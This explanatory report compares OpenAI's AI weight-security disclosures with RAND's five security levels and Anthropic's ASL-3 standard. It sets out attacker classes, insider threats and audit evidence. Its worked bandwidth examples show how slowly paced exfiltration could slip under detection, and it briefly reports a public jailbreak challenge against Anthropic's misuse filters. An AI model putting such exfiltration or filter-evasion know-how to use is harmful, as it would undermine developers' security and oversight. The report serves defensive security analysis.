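# OpenAI's Security Disclosures Compared with Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard and RAND's Security Levels

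## What a claim about weight security has to say

Once trained, a large AI model such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. AI companies guard them for commercial reasons and, increasingly, because a capable model in the wrong hands could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Several companies publish accounts of how they do this. OpenAI has published a number of them since 2024, and readers can learn much more from some than from others.

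OpenAI's security disclosures can be compared with two outside texts. The research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels for AI systems, based on the class of attacker that a system could probably stop. In May 2025 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced that it had put its ASL-3 Security Standard into effect, a set of requirements for protecting weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. OpenAI's own account is spread across two posts from May and June 2024, its Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on severe risks, version 2 of April 2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European rules. Some of this may soon be out of date, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

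### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) described weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". Training sets those numbers, and RAND cites estimates that it cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, according to RAND. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights. These prices are for 2023 models, and the large gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact figures.

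A developer cannot recover control of a stolen copy of a model, because nearly everything it does to restrain the model happens outside the file. It monitors requests, closes abusers' accounts and filters outputs, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machine. OpenAI (2024) made this point in a comment to the US government on models whose weights anyone may download. It said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. It added that people who hold the weights can often remove the safeguards. OpenAI was discussing deliberate release, but a thief ends up in the same position. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, and refers to press reports about a Meta model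 in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Model weights have to be online to be useful, so a company can't simply keep them disconnected from the internet, as people do with cryptocurrency in the "cold wallets" OpenAI mentions. To answer a customer's question or let a researcher train the next model, the company has to decrypt the file and load it onto working machines. Encryption therefore protects the weights in storage but not while they are in use.

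The size of frontier model weights, which RAND puts in the terabytes, gives the defender an advantage. An egress control limits what data, or how much of it, can leave a protected computing environment, and one that limits the transfer rate can make theft slow enough to notice. For illustration, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but about 23 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had begun to limit the rate of outbound traffic. OpenAI's June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, described a different kind of egress control, a list of approved internet destinations with everything else blocked. Both companies could truthfully claim to have "egress controls", so a reader couldn't tell from that phrase alone which kind each one meant.

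### The person who already has a key

The US cybersecurity agency CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. A narrower definition is more useful for weight security, covering employees, contractors and partners' employees who have, or can request, legitimate access to the systems that hold the weights.

An outside hacker usually needs several steps to get in, such as sending a deceptive email, stealing a password and moving from one machine to a better one. Each step gives the defender a chance to block the attack or notice it. An insider already has access, with a genuine password, a company laptop and requests that look routine. Prompt software updates and strong passwords help a great deal against the hacker but do almost nothing against the insider. The company has to limit what an authorised person can do alone.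 This means giving fewer people access, having staff use a model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights file, requiring a second person's consent and monitoring outgoing data.

The two problems overlap, since a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee could. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who impersonate them. Measures against outsiders generally do less to stop insiders, so a company can defend itself decently against outsiders and hardly at all against its own staff. RAND's second level describes roughly such a company. Its threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

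### Five questions

RAND argued that outsiders need to understand how a company's security measures "translate into actual security". The answers to five questions show how much a published claim helps them understand this.

1. Which asset does the claim cover?
2. Which adversary does the company mean to stop?
3. Which control does it use?
4. Is the control in force, promised or only an illustration?
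5. What evidence backs the claim?

A claim about weight security has to say which copies of the weights it covers, because they are seldom a single file in a single place. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the service open to customers, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. OpenAI's June 2024 post concerns the research environment, so readers can't assume its claims apply to the machines that serve ChatGPT. RAND points out that a thief needs only one less secure copy, however well the others are protected.

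A claim that weights are secure has to say which attackers they are secure against. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking, from exploiting old software to bribery and armed break-in, and warns that heavy spending against one kind does not make up for a gap in another. Anthropic's fuller report on the ASL-3 protections includes criminal groups and corporate spies among the attackers the company means to stop, and puts state programmes that specifically target the company out of scope. This is specific enough for readers to dispute where Anthropic drew the line.

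A control is a mechanism, but companies often offer something else instead. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect research infrastructure, including unreleased weights. OpenAI identified an asset and an adversary, but it reported spending rather than a control.

Small differences in wording can show whether a control is in force or only planned. In October 2024 Anthropic published what it called "non-binding" descriptions of planned safeguards, including a rule that access to weights would need more than one person's authorisation. Seven months later its ASL-3 report described that rule as implemented. The control was much the same in both texts, but only the later one supports a claim that it was in force. OpenAI's June 2024 post is less clear. One passage states without qualification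 that access to storage containing weights requires multi-party approval, meaning that one person alone cannot grant it. Further down, the same rule appears in a list that opens with "These measures may include". Together the passages suggest that the rule was in force, though the list alone would leave this uncertain. The six measures in OpenAI's May 2024 post are more clearly goals, since OpenAI wrote that attaining them would take research and investment.

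The last element is evidence, or assurance, meaning the grounds for believing that a control exists and works as described. A company's own word is the weakest kind. An outside audit or a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, is better, but how much better depends on who did it, when, and what they examined. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had tested its research environment, but did not give the firm's name or findings. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* cites SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine a company's general controls over a period, and certification under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. These are evidence of general information security, which is related to protecting weights but not the same. OpenAI called the protection of weights "a bespoke security problem" for which existing compliance schemes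 would need customising. The same limitation applies to Anthropic, which also lists both credentials.

### Three sentences compared

The first claim below is OpenAI's wording in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The second condenses what OpenAI wrote in June 2024, and the third is invented.

| Claim | Asset | Adversary | Control | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Access is tightly managed" | Not in the sentence | None | None | Present tense | None |
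| "Access requires multi-party approval" | Not in the sentence | Implied: one person, or one stolen account | Yes | In force, on the company's word | None |
| "No one person can read the weights, as an outside auditor confirmed in a named month" | The weights | Any one person acting alone | A result, without the mechanism | In force in that month | An audit with a date |

A claim that scores poorly on its own can score better in context. OpenAI's phrase "tightly managed" appears in a passage about frontier models, and the next page gives examples of the company's access controls, including multi-party approval. It would be unfair to quote the vague sentence without them. Likewise, the June 2024 post names the asset that is missing from the condensed version of the second claim.

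The third claim, that no one person can read the weights, requires more than the second, that two people must approve access. An approval rule applies only when access is granted. After that, one person may hold the access alone until it expires. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts both fit this pattern: a colleague authorises the request, and the permission then runs for a limited time. Neither account would support the third claim, which requires a second person or a technical barrier to prevent sole access during use as well. OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes makes it "vital to allow exceptions", with other controls to compensate, so a reader would want to know whether those exceptions can apply to the approval rule.

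Even the invented sentence leaves questions unanswered. Two colleagues might still collude. The auditor might have tried to read the weights and failed, or might only have read the policy that forbids it. The word "confirmed" also means little unless the auditor is named.

### Disclosure, strength and verification

The five questions measure how specific a company's disclosure is, not how strong its security is or how well anyone has verified it. The strength of the security depends on the company's systems and on who attacks them, so the company with the fuller answers is not necessarily the safer one.

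A company that discloses little about its security may still be secure. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences, and OpenAI says openly that it withholds the details of how it detects intruders. That is sensible, since attackers could use those details to avoid detection. More specific disclosures may also reveal weaknesses. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic called its new egress limits preliminary and said that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. A rival that didn't disclose its own exceptions would look more secure without being any safer. In the same month, Anthropic amended its standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only a narrower group. Readers could see that the requirement had shrunk because the company had written down whom it covered.

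Verified security can still be weak. An auditor may correctly confirm that a company does everything it claims to do, even if those measures are modest. Complete openness wouldn't settle how strong a given control is either. RAND's interviewees all understood the proposal to limit the rate at which data can leave systems with access to weights, but they argued heatedly over it. Some thought such limits were an extremely useful safeguard, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

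The objection that specific disclosures help attackers and prove nothing is right about some details and wrong about others. Describing how a company detects intrusions would help an intruder, so the company has a fairly good reason to keep that secret. It is much less clear what an intruder gains from learning which class of attacker the company has planned for, whether a rule is already in force, or which firm tested it and in what month. Secrecy is therefore a rather weak explanation for leaving out the date of an audit.

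## RAND's five security levels

Companies need agreed classes of attacker to say which class they have planned for, and RAND published a set in May 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers by what they can bring to an operation, estimates which attacks each class could carry out, and bases the security levels on the results.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest included government security specialists and prominent people from the security industry. RAND drew its list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of attacking, from these interviews and from published cases. The researchers included a vector if they found a real example of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for examples that are not public. RAND relied on this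 last criterion for a few advanced techniques used by states, so readers have to take those on trust.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's operational capacity (OC) classes run from OC1 to OC5. The classes apply to individual operations, so the same hacking group might run an OC2 operation against a target it picked at random and an OC3 operation against one it badly wants.

| Class | Typical case | People | Time | Budget | Already in hand |
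|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
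| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

Insiders fit poorly in the OC3 row, since they have much less money and skill than a crime syndicate but start with access. RAND put them there because defending against them takes a comparable investment.

Each budget covers a single operation and excludes whatever the attacker has already built. A state that already owns hacking tools pays little to reuse them, so $10 million is not the price of stealing a model. OC4 and OC5 also differ in how often the operations happen. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few they care about most. Whether a company needs to worry about OC5 therefore depends partly on how much a government wants its model.

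RAND defines each security level by the OC class with the same number. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, and an SL3 system can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders. The definitions of SL2 and SL4 cover only "most" of the operations in their classes. The definition of SL5 is more tentative, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

### Reading one row of the estimates

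A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has found yet, so no patch exists. An attacker who finds one can exploit it without help from anyone inside the company. Nevo and colleagues estimated how likely a single operation from each class is to find and exploit one.

| Class | Score (1 to 5) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | 2 | 20–40% |
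| OC3 | 4 | 60–80% |
| OC4 | 5 | Over 80% |
| OC5 | 5 | Over 80% |

The assumed target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. An attack counts as a success if the flaw brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several other defences still protect them. The 60–80% figure for an OC3 group is therefore its chance of completing one useful step against such a company, not of stealing a model.

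RAND generally introduced a defence against a given attack vector at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. OC2 attackers score 2 on individual zero-days, so a company aiming for SL2 already has to take them into account. At that level RAND asks for rewards to outsiders who report flaws and for a security team that searches the company's own systems for them, though these measures will not find every flaw. From SL3 upwards, RAND tells companies to assume that the attacker may have a zero-day. It asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely, four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5.

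RAND describes a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but the cut-off between 1 and 2 is a 20% chance of success for each operation. If ten attackers each had a 20% chance and their results were independent, at least one would succeed about 89% of the time. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall odds. This should matter most for the least capable attackers, because amateurs are numerous, while OC5 operations are rare.

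Moving from SL3 to SL4 also adds new kinds of attack. Nine vectors in RAND's table score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, though RAND counts eight such vectors in its text and "about a dozen" in its summary. They include armed break-in, planting a job candidate, and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. A company with thorough defenses against criminals may never have had reason to consider any of these attacks.

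### The level and its checklist

RAND defines each security level by which attackers a system can stop. It also gives each level a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates such a system needs at minimum. The lists are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. A company that says "we are at SL3" could mean that it can stop the attackers in the definition or that its systems and staff practices meet the benchmark, and the two claims need different evidence.

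Completing the benchmark doesn't prove that a company has achieved the intended security. The most ordinary reason is that people make mistakes when they install things. Incorrect configuration is one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, and RAND estimates that even an amateur has a 20–40% chance of exploiting it at an average company. A company may own every tool on the list but have set one up badly, or have forgotten an old copy of the weights on a server the tools don't cover.

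Another reason is that the benchmarks can only address known attacks. RAND assumes that some attack vectors, especially those available to states, are still unknown to security experts. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A list based mainly on known cases will probably underestimate the strongest attackers, which is a particular problem at SL4 and SL5.

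The benchmarks include some direct tests of whether the security works. At SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team to try to break in, using an employee's credentials and access to the system's design and code. At SL4, it adds automated and manual attempts to get the weights out of the protected environment. If a strong team tries hard and fails, that is much better evidence of security than a completed checklist, though it shows only what that team could do at that time.

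A missing item does not prove failure either. RAND says that the best arrangement for a particular company may differ from the benchmark, and that the lists should inform security teams' decisions "rather than supersede them". Repeatedly falling short of the list is a cause for concern unless the company achieves the same goal by other means.

RAND published its lists, even though they prove little, because companies left to define their own requirements can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of good security. That may be tolerable when a breach harms only the company, but RAND thinks it is a problem when the harm could spread to everyone else. RAND also accepts that a prescriptive list can draw attention away from what a particular company needs, so the benchmarks are a compromise. Readers who would rather see security tested will find them most useful for noticing what a company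 has left out.

### Where the weights sit, from SL1 to SL5

The requirements for storing weights become stricter at higher levels. At SL1, the company encrypts the weights with keys of at least 128 bits, in storage and when they cross an untrusted network. It keeps most copies with an ordinary cloud provider and trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company devices and accounts.

At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers, not on laptops. The minimum key length rises to 256 bits, and a dedicated system protects the keys so that they are never stored as plain text. Researchers may copy the weights to other servers if every copy meets the same rules. The company must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search for them.

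At SL3, researchers can no longer make their own copies of the weights. The company keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that it doesn't share with other organisations or use for less secure work. If it uses a cloud provider, it needs a network reserved for sensitive data, and RAND gives the example of Amazon's GovCloud rather than the standard Amazon service. SL3 also restricts how authorised staff can access the weights, mainly to guard against insiders.

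Under SL4, the weights are kept in an environment that is physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. The hardware limits how much data can leave, for example through low-capacity cables, so that an attacker who controls the software can't remove the limit. RAND suggests capping total output at perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, but says the right figure needs more research. It suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these requirements.

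RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on one further SL4 measure, confidential computing. The processor decrypts the weights inside a sealed area that runs only code the company has audited in advance. That code can return the model's answer but not the weights or the decryption key. Ordinary encryption leaves the weights exposed while a model is running, and confidential computing reduces that exposure. In mid-2024 RAND judged the technology immature for AI chips and said existing versions did not protect against physical attacks.

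RAND described two arrangements for SL5. In one, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, up to a total of 50 gigabytes a month. In the other, the weights stay inside tamper-proof devices that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. These would resemble the devices that already protect the most sensitive encryption keys on the internet, but RAND knew of no existing version for AI models. RAND expected companies to use the isolated network for training and the devices for serving customers.

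Two of these numbers are misleading on their own. The minimum key length stops rising at SL2, so 256-bit encryption is consistent with every level from SL2 to SL5. The higher levels differ in where the company decrypts the weights and who or what can reach them there. The output caps are also hard to compare. For a two-terabyte model, the SL4 cap of 5% a year allows 100 gigabytes a year, while the SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes a month allows 600. The SL5 cap looks looser, but it applies to reviewed transfers from a network with no routine connection to the outside, whereas the SL4 cap applies to connections that run all the time.

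Even a strict cap may give less protection than the model's full size suggests. At 100 gigabytes a year, copying the two-terabyte model would take 20 years. But RAND warns that a compressed copy, or only part of a model, might still be dangerous, and advises companies to assume that the useful portion is at most a tenth of the full size. A thief who needed only a tenth would finish in two years, unless the company had set a lower cap to account for this.

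### How long, and what to do first

Nevo and colleagues named eight urgent priorities, none of which was then comprehensively in place across frontier AI companies. They thought a company could achieve most of the eight within about a year if it made the effort, but they did not give a timetable for each security level.

The list starts with a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights. RAND then recommended that companies gather all copies into a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and make the remaining routes to the weights harder to abuse. It also recommended insider-threat programmes, several layers of defence, and outside teams able to imitate realistic attackers. The last and hardest of the eight priorities was confidential computing. The priorities come from different security levels, and completing them all in a year would not put a company at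 any particular level. Gathering the copies is probably the most basic priority, since a company can't limit access to copies it has lost track of.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5, the top level, was "currently not possible", and that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and install. It expected companies to need help from the national security community. Because the measures would take so long, RAND wanted work to begin soon on physical bandwidth limits, the special devices for holding weights, and isolated networks for training and research. It generally advises finishing one level before investing in the next, but says a company that must climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest work early, alongside the basics.

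Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, later wrote a proposal for the US government, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He wrote that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the highest-priority state operations, and that the country was still "years away" from having one. He doubted that companies would close the gap alone, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. He proposed a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that would run models but not train them, and then full-scale secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would not have to move every model into these centres, but it would have the option if a model turned out to be important enough.

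### Where the scale is weak

The estimates rest on expert judgement. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's single list for SL5 is therefore a compromise between conflicting views, and I would put much more weight on the lower levels.

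No one certifies companies at these levels, so a company that gives itself a level is assessing its own security. RAND wrote that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In a separate report on how other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals, enforce security rules, RAND identified four things that a compliance regime needs: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. The security levels provide a draft of the requirements but not the other three. Outsiders can still ask a company exactly what it means by a level, which is hard to do with a phrase like "industry-leading security".

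The benchmarks also become outdated. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and attacks specific to AI systems. They did not mark the search for zero-days, although AI tools may well help with that too. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans at offensive cyber operations and concluded that the agents had become too capable for the simpler test settings. They called for tests in which defenders detect the attack and respond. Until researchers run more of these tests, it is hard to say how far a novice with an agent would get against a company with a competent security team.

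Better attack tools affect the benchmarks more than the definitions. RAND defines OC3 by comparison with what ten experienced professionals could do in several months. If one amateur with AI agents can do as much, that amateur is running an OC3 operation, and SL3 still means a system that can likely stop it. Assumptions about who belongs in each class do go out of date, as do the feasibility scores and possibly the list of sufficient measures. A company that met the SL2 benchmark in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer be at SL2, so the date of a claimed level matters. Nevo expects attackers to benefit first, because they can use a new tool at once, while defenders have to evaluate it, approve it and coordinate its installation.

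Changes in the models could also weaken a benchmark. RAND acknowledges that output caps might no longer be workable if much smaller models became dangerous.

### The SL5 standard and algorithmic insights

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into something companies could build. The project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security figures. It aims to let American AI companies switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. According to the paper, current best practice falls short of SL5, and on the present path AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches that level.

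The first revision of the SL5 standard, from 2026, concentrates on the work that takes longest, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and building up an organisation's skills. Companies cannot do this at short notice, and the standard argues that they have to start now if SL5 is to remain possible by 2028 or 2029. Some of its requirements only approximate what governments can do, and it identifies where state involvement may eventually be necessary. The standard seriously addresses the complaint that SL5 was a list of things nobody could buy. It is less useful for judging whether a company has reached SL3, for which no comparable standard or certifier has appeared.

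RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for facilities that run finished models at SL5, the top level. The design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. Its drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software. It also doesn't cover training, where researchers need much freer access to the weights.

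The original scale covers only the theft of weights, but a company's methods for making better models may also be worth stealing. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who learned the latest methods could save years of research without copying any weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in July 2026, extends its approach to these methods. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

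The defences differ from those for model weights because the secrets are so small. An output cap that would delay the theft of two terabytes for years would not stop someone from leaking a few lines of code or describing a method in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary company practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication, all of which would be hard on a research culture that depends on people talking to each other. RAND leaves each company to decide which insights justify these restrictions, and a company's level for its weights does not determine its level for its methods.

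## Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic had security requirements before RAND published its scale. They are part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which bases a model's safeguards on its capabilities. Anthropic issued the policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) has a deployment standard to protect against misuse through Anthropic's products and a security standard to protect against model theft. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2, which required security that could likely stop most opportunistic attackers.

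The text of the ASL-3 Security Standard most relevant here is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in the same month that Anthropic announced it had activated the standard.

### Attackers in and out of scope

The standard's goal is for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic attached no probability to "highly", and "most" would be very vague without the two lists of attackers that follow it.

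The ASL-3 Security Standard covers attacks by hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees, though a footnote excludes employees who have or can request access to the weights. It covers state-sponsored programmes only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with a new chain of exploits or by recruiting an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attack chains around zero-days.

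The standard therefore covers some attacks by an intelligence service but not others. Anthropic aims to stop an attack that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but the standard doesn't apply to one designed for Anthropic alone. RAND likewise classifies operations rather than the groups behind them.

The ASL-3 standard excludes the strongest attackers because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. At this level, Anthropic was most concerned that the model could help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from that help. The argument is reasonable if an attacker who steals the weights keeps them, but weaker if the attacker sells, shares or loses them, because people with a basic technical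 education could then get a copy without safeguards.

"Corporate espionage teams" is the vaguest entry on the list because Anthropic set no upper limit on their size or budget. Read literally, it includes a team from one of the world's largest technology companies, which might have resources closer to a state's than to a criminal gang's.

### What Anthropic has to show

Anthropic must satisfy four criteria to meet the standard. The first, threat modelling, requires the company to work out which attackers could reach which assets and by what route. It must use a recognised method such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and plan how to keep the analysis current.

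The second and longest criterion, on security frameworks, covers strong perimeters and access controls around the weights, protection of the hardware and software supply chain, and monitoring that includes traps for intruders. It also covers staffing and alignment with existing guidance. The third criterion requires Anthropic to plan audits of the design and operation of its security. The fourth requires it to document how its models meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's machines.

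These criteria mostly set out what Anthropic has to argue and leave the choice of measures to Anthropic. Where Anthropic did name measures, it introduced them with phrases such as "We expect this will include". The one number that looks firm is for staffing. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of employees in security and related work, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2%. A year earlier it had put the share at around 8% and said it would grow. The two figures may count different jobs, and a fast-growing company can add security staff while their share falls. The percentage also measures effort, which is a poor guide to how hard the weights are to steal.

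The audit criterion requires Anthropic only to "develop plans" to audit its security and share the findings with management. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat analysis, a sample-based test of whether controls work, and attacks by reputable outside experts. It does not have to publish the results. Staff write a report arguing that the company has met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether it has, and no outsider has to agree. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and must renew the approval at least once a year.

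In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would delete the model's weights if it could neither meet the standard nor find an equivalent interim measure. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company met the standard when it released Claude Opus 4. The threat analysis covers six routes. Attackers could get in through employees' devices, the supply chain, cloud systems or physical attacks, which include coercing an employee. The other two routes are privilege escalation, in which an attacker with limited access gains more, and getting the data out.

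Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls against these routes. It singled out four: two-party authorization for access to the weights, software allowlisting, change management and limits on outgoing bandwidth. It summarised others by category, partly because security professionals would already know them. The number of controls is a poor measure of how strong the security is, since one control might be a company-wide system and another a setting on a laptop.

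Software allowlisting means that a work computer runs only programs the company has approved in advance. Ordinary antivirus software lets a program run unless it recognises the program as harmful, so it can miss new malware. Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A skilled intruder may be able to do damage with programs already on the list.

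Change management protects the software that handles the model weights. An attacker who can't copy the weights directly might alter this software so that it sends them out. Anthropic requires extra review for some changes, a cryptographic signature showing who made each change, and a named team responsible for the most sensitive code. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. This lets engineers work at a reasonable speed, but it makes part of the review depend on how reliable Claude is.

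The familiar measures include physical login keys, centralised security logs, a restricted list of hardware suppliers, and honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract intruders. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic mentioned using fake model weights as decoys and regularly sweeping its premises for surveillance equipment. Partners that host its models must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders, and separation of Anthropic's systems from others.

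### The bandwidth limit in numbers

Anthropic presented most of its controls as established good practice but called the bandwidth limit "experimental". The limit slows a thief down, and security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth.

Anthropic has not published its own figures, so these are invented. Suppose the weights take up three terabytes, the cap is five megabytes a second, and ordinary work uses four. The thief can either take the whole capacity and disrupt other people's work, or stay within the unused one megabyte a second.

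| Data the thief needs | At 5 MB a second | At 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file (3 TB) | 6.9 days | 34.7 days |
| A tenth of it (300 GB) | 16.7 hours | 3.5 days |

If the security team needs 48 hours to notice and stop a transfer, the cap protects the whole file at either rate. It doesn't protect a compressed copy a tenth of the size, which could be transferred in under 17 hours at full speed. RAND's advice to assume that a tenth might be enough therefore greatly lowers the cap that counts as safe.

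The slower transfer takes longer than 48 hours, but it may never look unusual. A thief could send 0.1 megabytes a second and finish the small copy in 35 days without causing a visible jump in traffic. To guard against this, the company would have to inspect the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume, or set a much lower cap. A cap of about 0.12 megabytes a second would make the small copy take at least 30 days. That is roughly 20,000 words of text a second, which might be enough for a small chat service but far too little for researchers who move large files all day.

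Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it expected limits on outbound data to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so the limits of May 2025 were presumably not yet that low. Setting them had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, in case it eventually had to move the weights onto one.

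### The standard under the five questions

The standard clearly states that it covers model weights, including those on partners' machines. Anthropic protects customer data and other intellectual property under its wider security programme. The standard is most specific about adversaries, and a reader can usually find out whether Anthropic claims to stop a given class of attacker.

The standard mostly gives categories of controls, while the activation report names specific mechanisms and explains what several of them do. The public still cannot see the full set, since the table matching measures to criteria leaves out, according to Anthropic, some of the controls it had put in place for ASL-3. It is fairly clear which controls exist, because the report describes them in the present or past tense and marks the bandwidth limits as preliminary.

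Evidence is the weakest part of Anthropic's ASL-3 disclosures. Anthropic said outside audits of its initial ASL-3 design had produced important suggestions for improvement. It did not name the auditors, date their work or publish their findings. Anthropic said it also uses penetration testers to test the working system, but it gave no results.

Anthropic has published much more evidence for the deployment half of ASL-3 than for the security half. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the internal case that the company's filters resist misuse. In a public challenge against an earlier version of those filters, 339 people got past them on the first harmful question, but only four did so on all eight, and those four needed an average of 50 hours. Anthropic also explained why these results might overstate the strength of the filters it later deployed.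 It has published nothing comparable on attempts to steal model weights, such as how far a hired team got or how long the company took to notice, although a redacted summary would have been possible there too.

### RAND's place in the standard

In the first RSP, Anthropic said that its outline of ASL-3 security drew on RAND's forthcoming report. It promised that, once the report was out, it would publish a more comprehensive list of the measures it had implemented. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic does not seem to have published the list.

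Anthropic has published several partial substitutes. In October 2024 it described 17 groups of planned controls, some already in place. The activation report, published in May 2025, described a selection from more than 100 controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has an appendix of about two pages on weight security, partly under the heading "Notable security controls". Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 has a section with the same heading. Outsiders can learn a good deal about Anthropic's methods from these documents, but they are selections, so readers cannot use them to check whether a control is missing.

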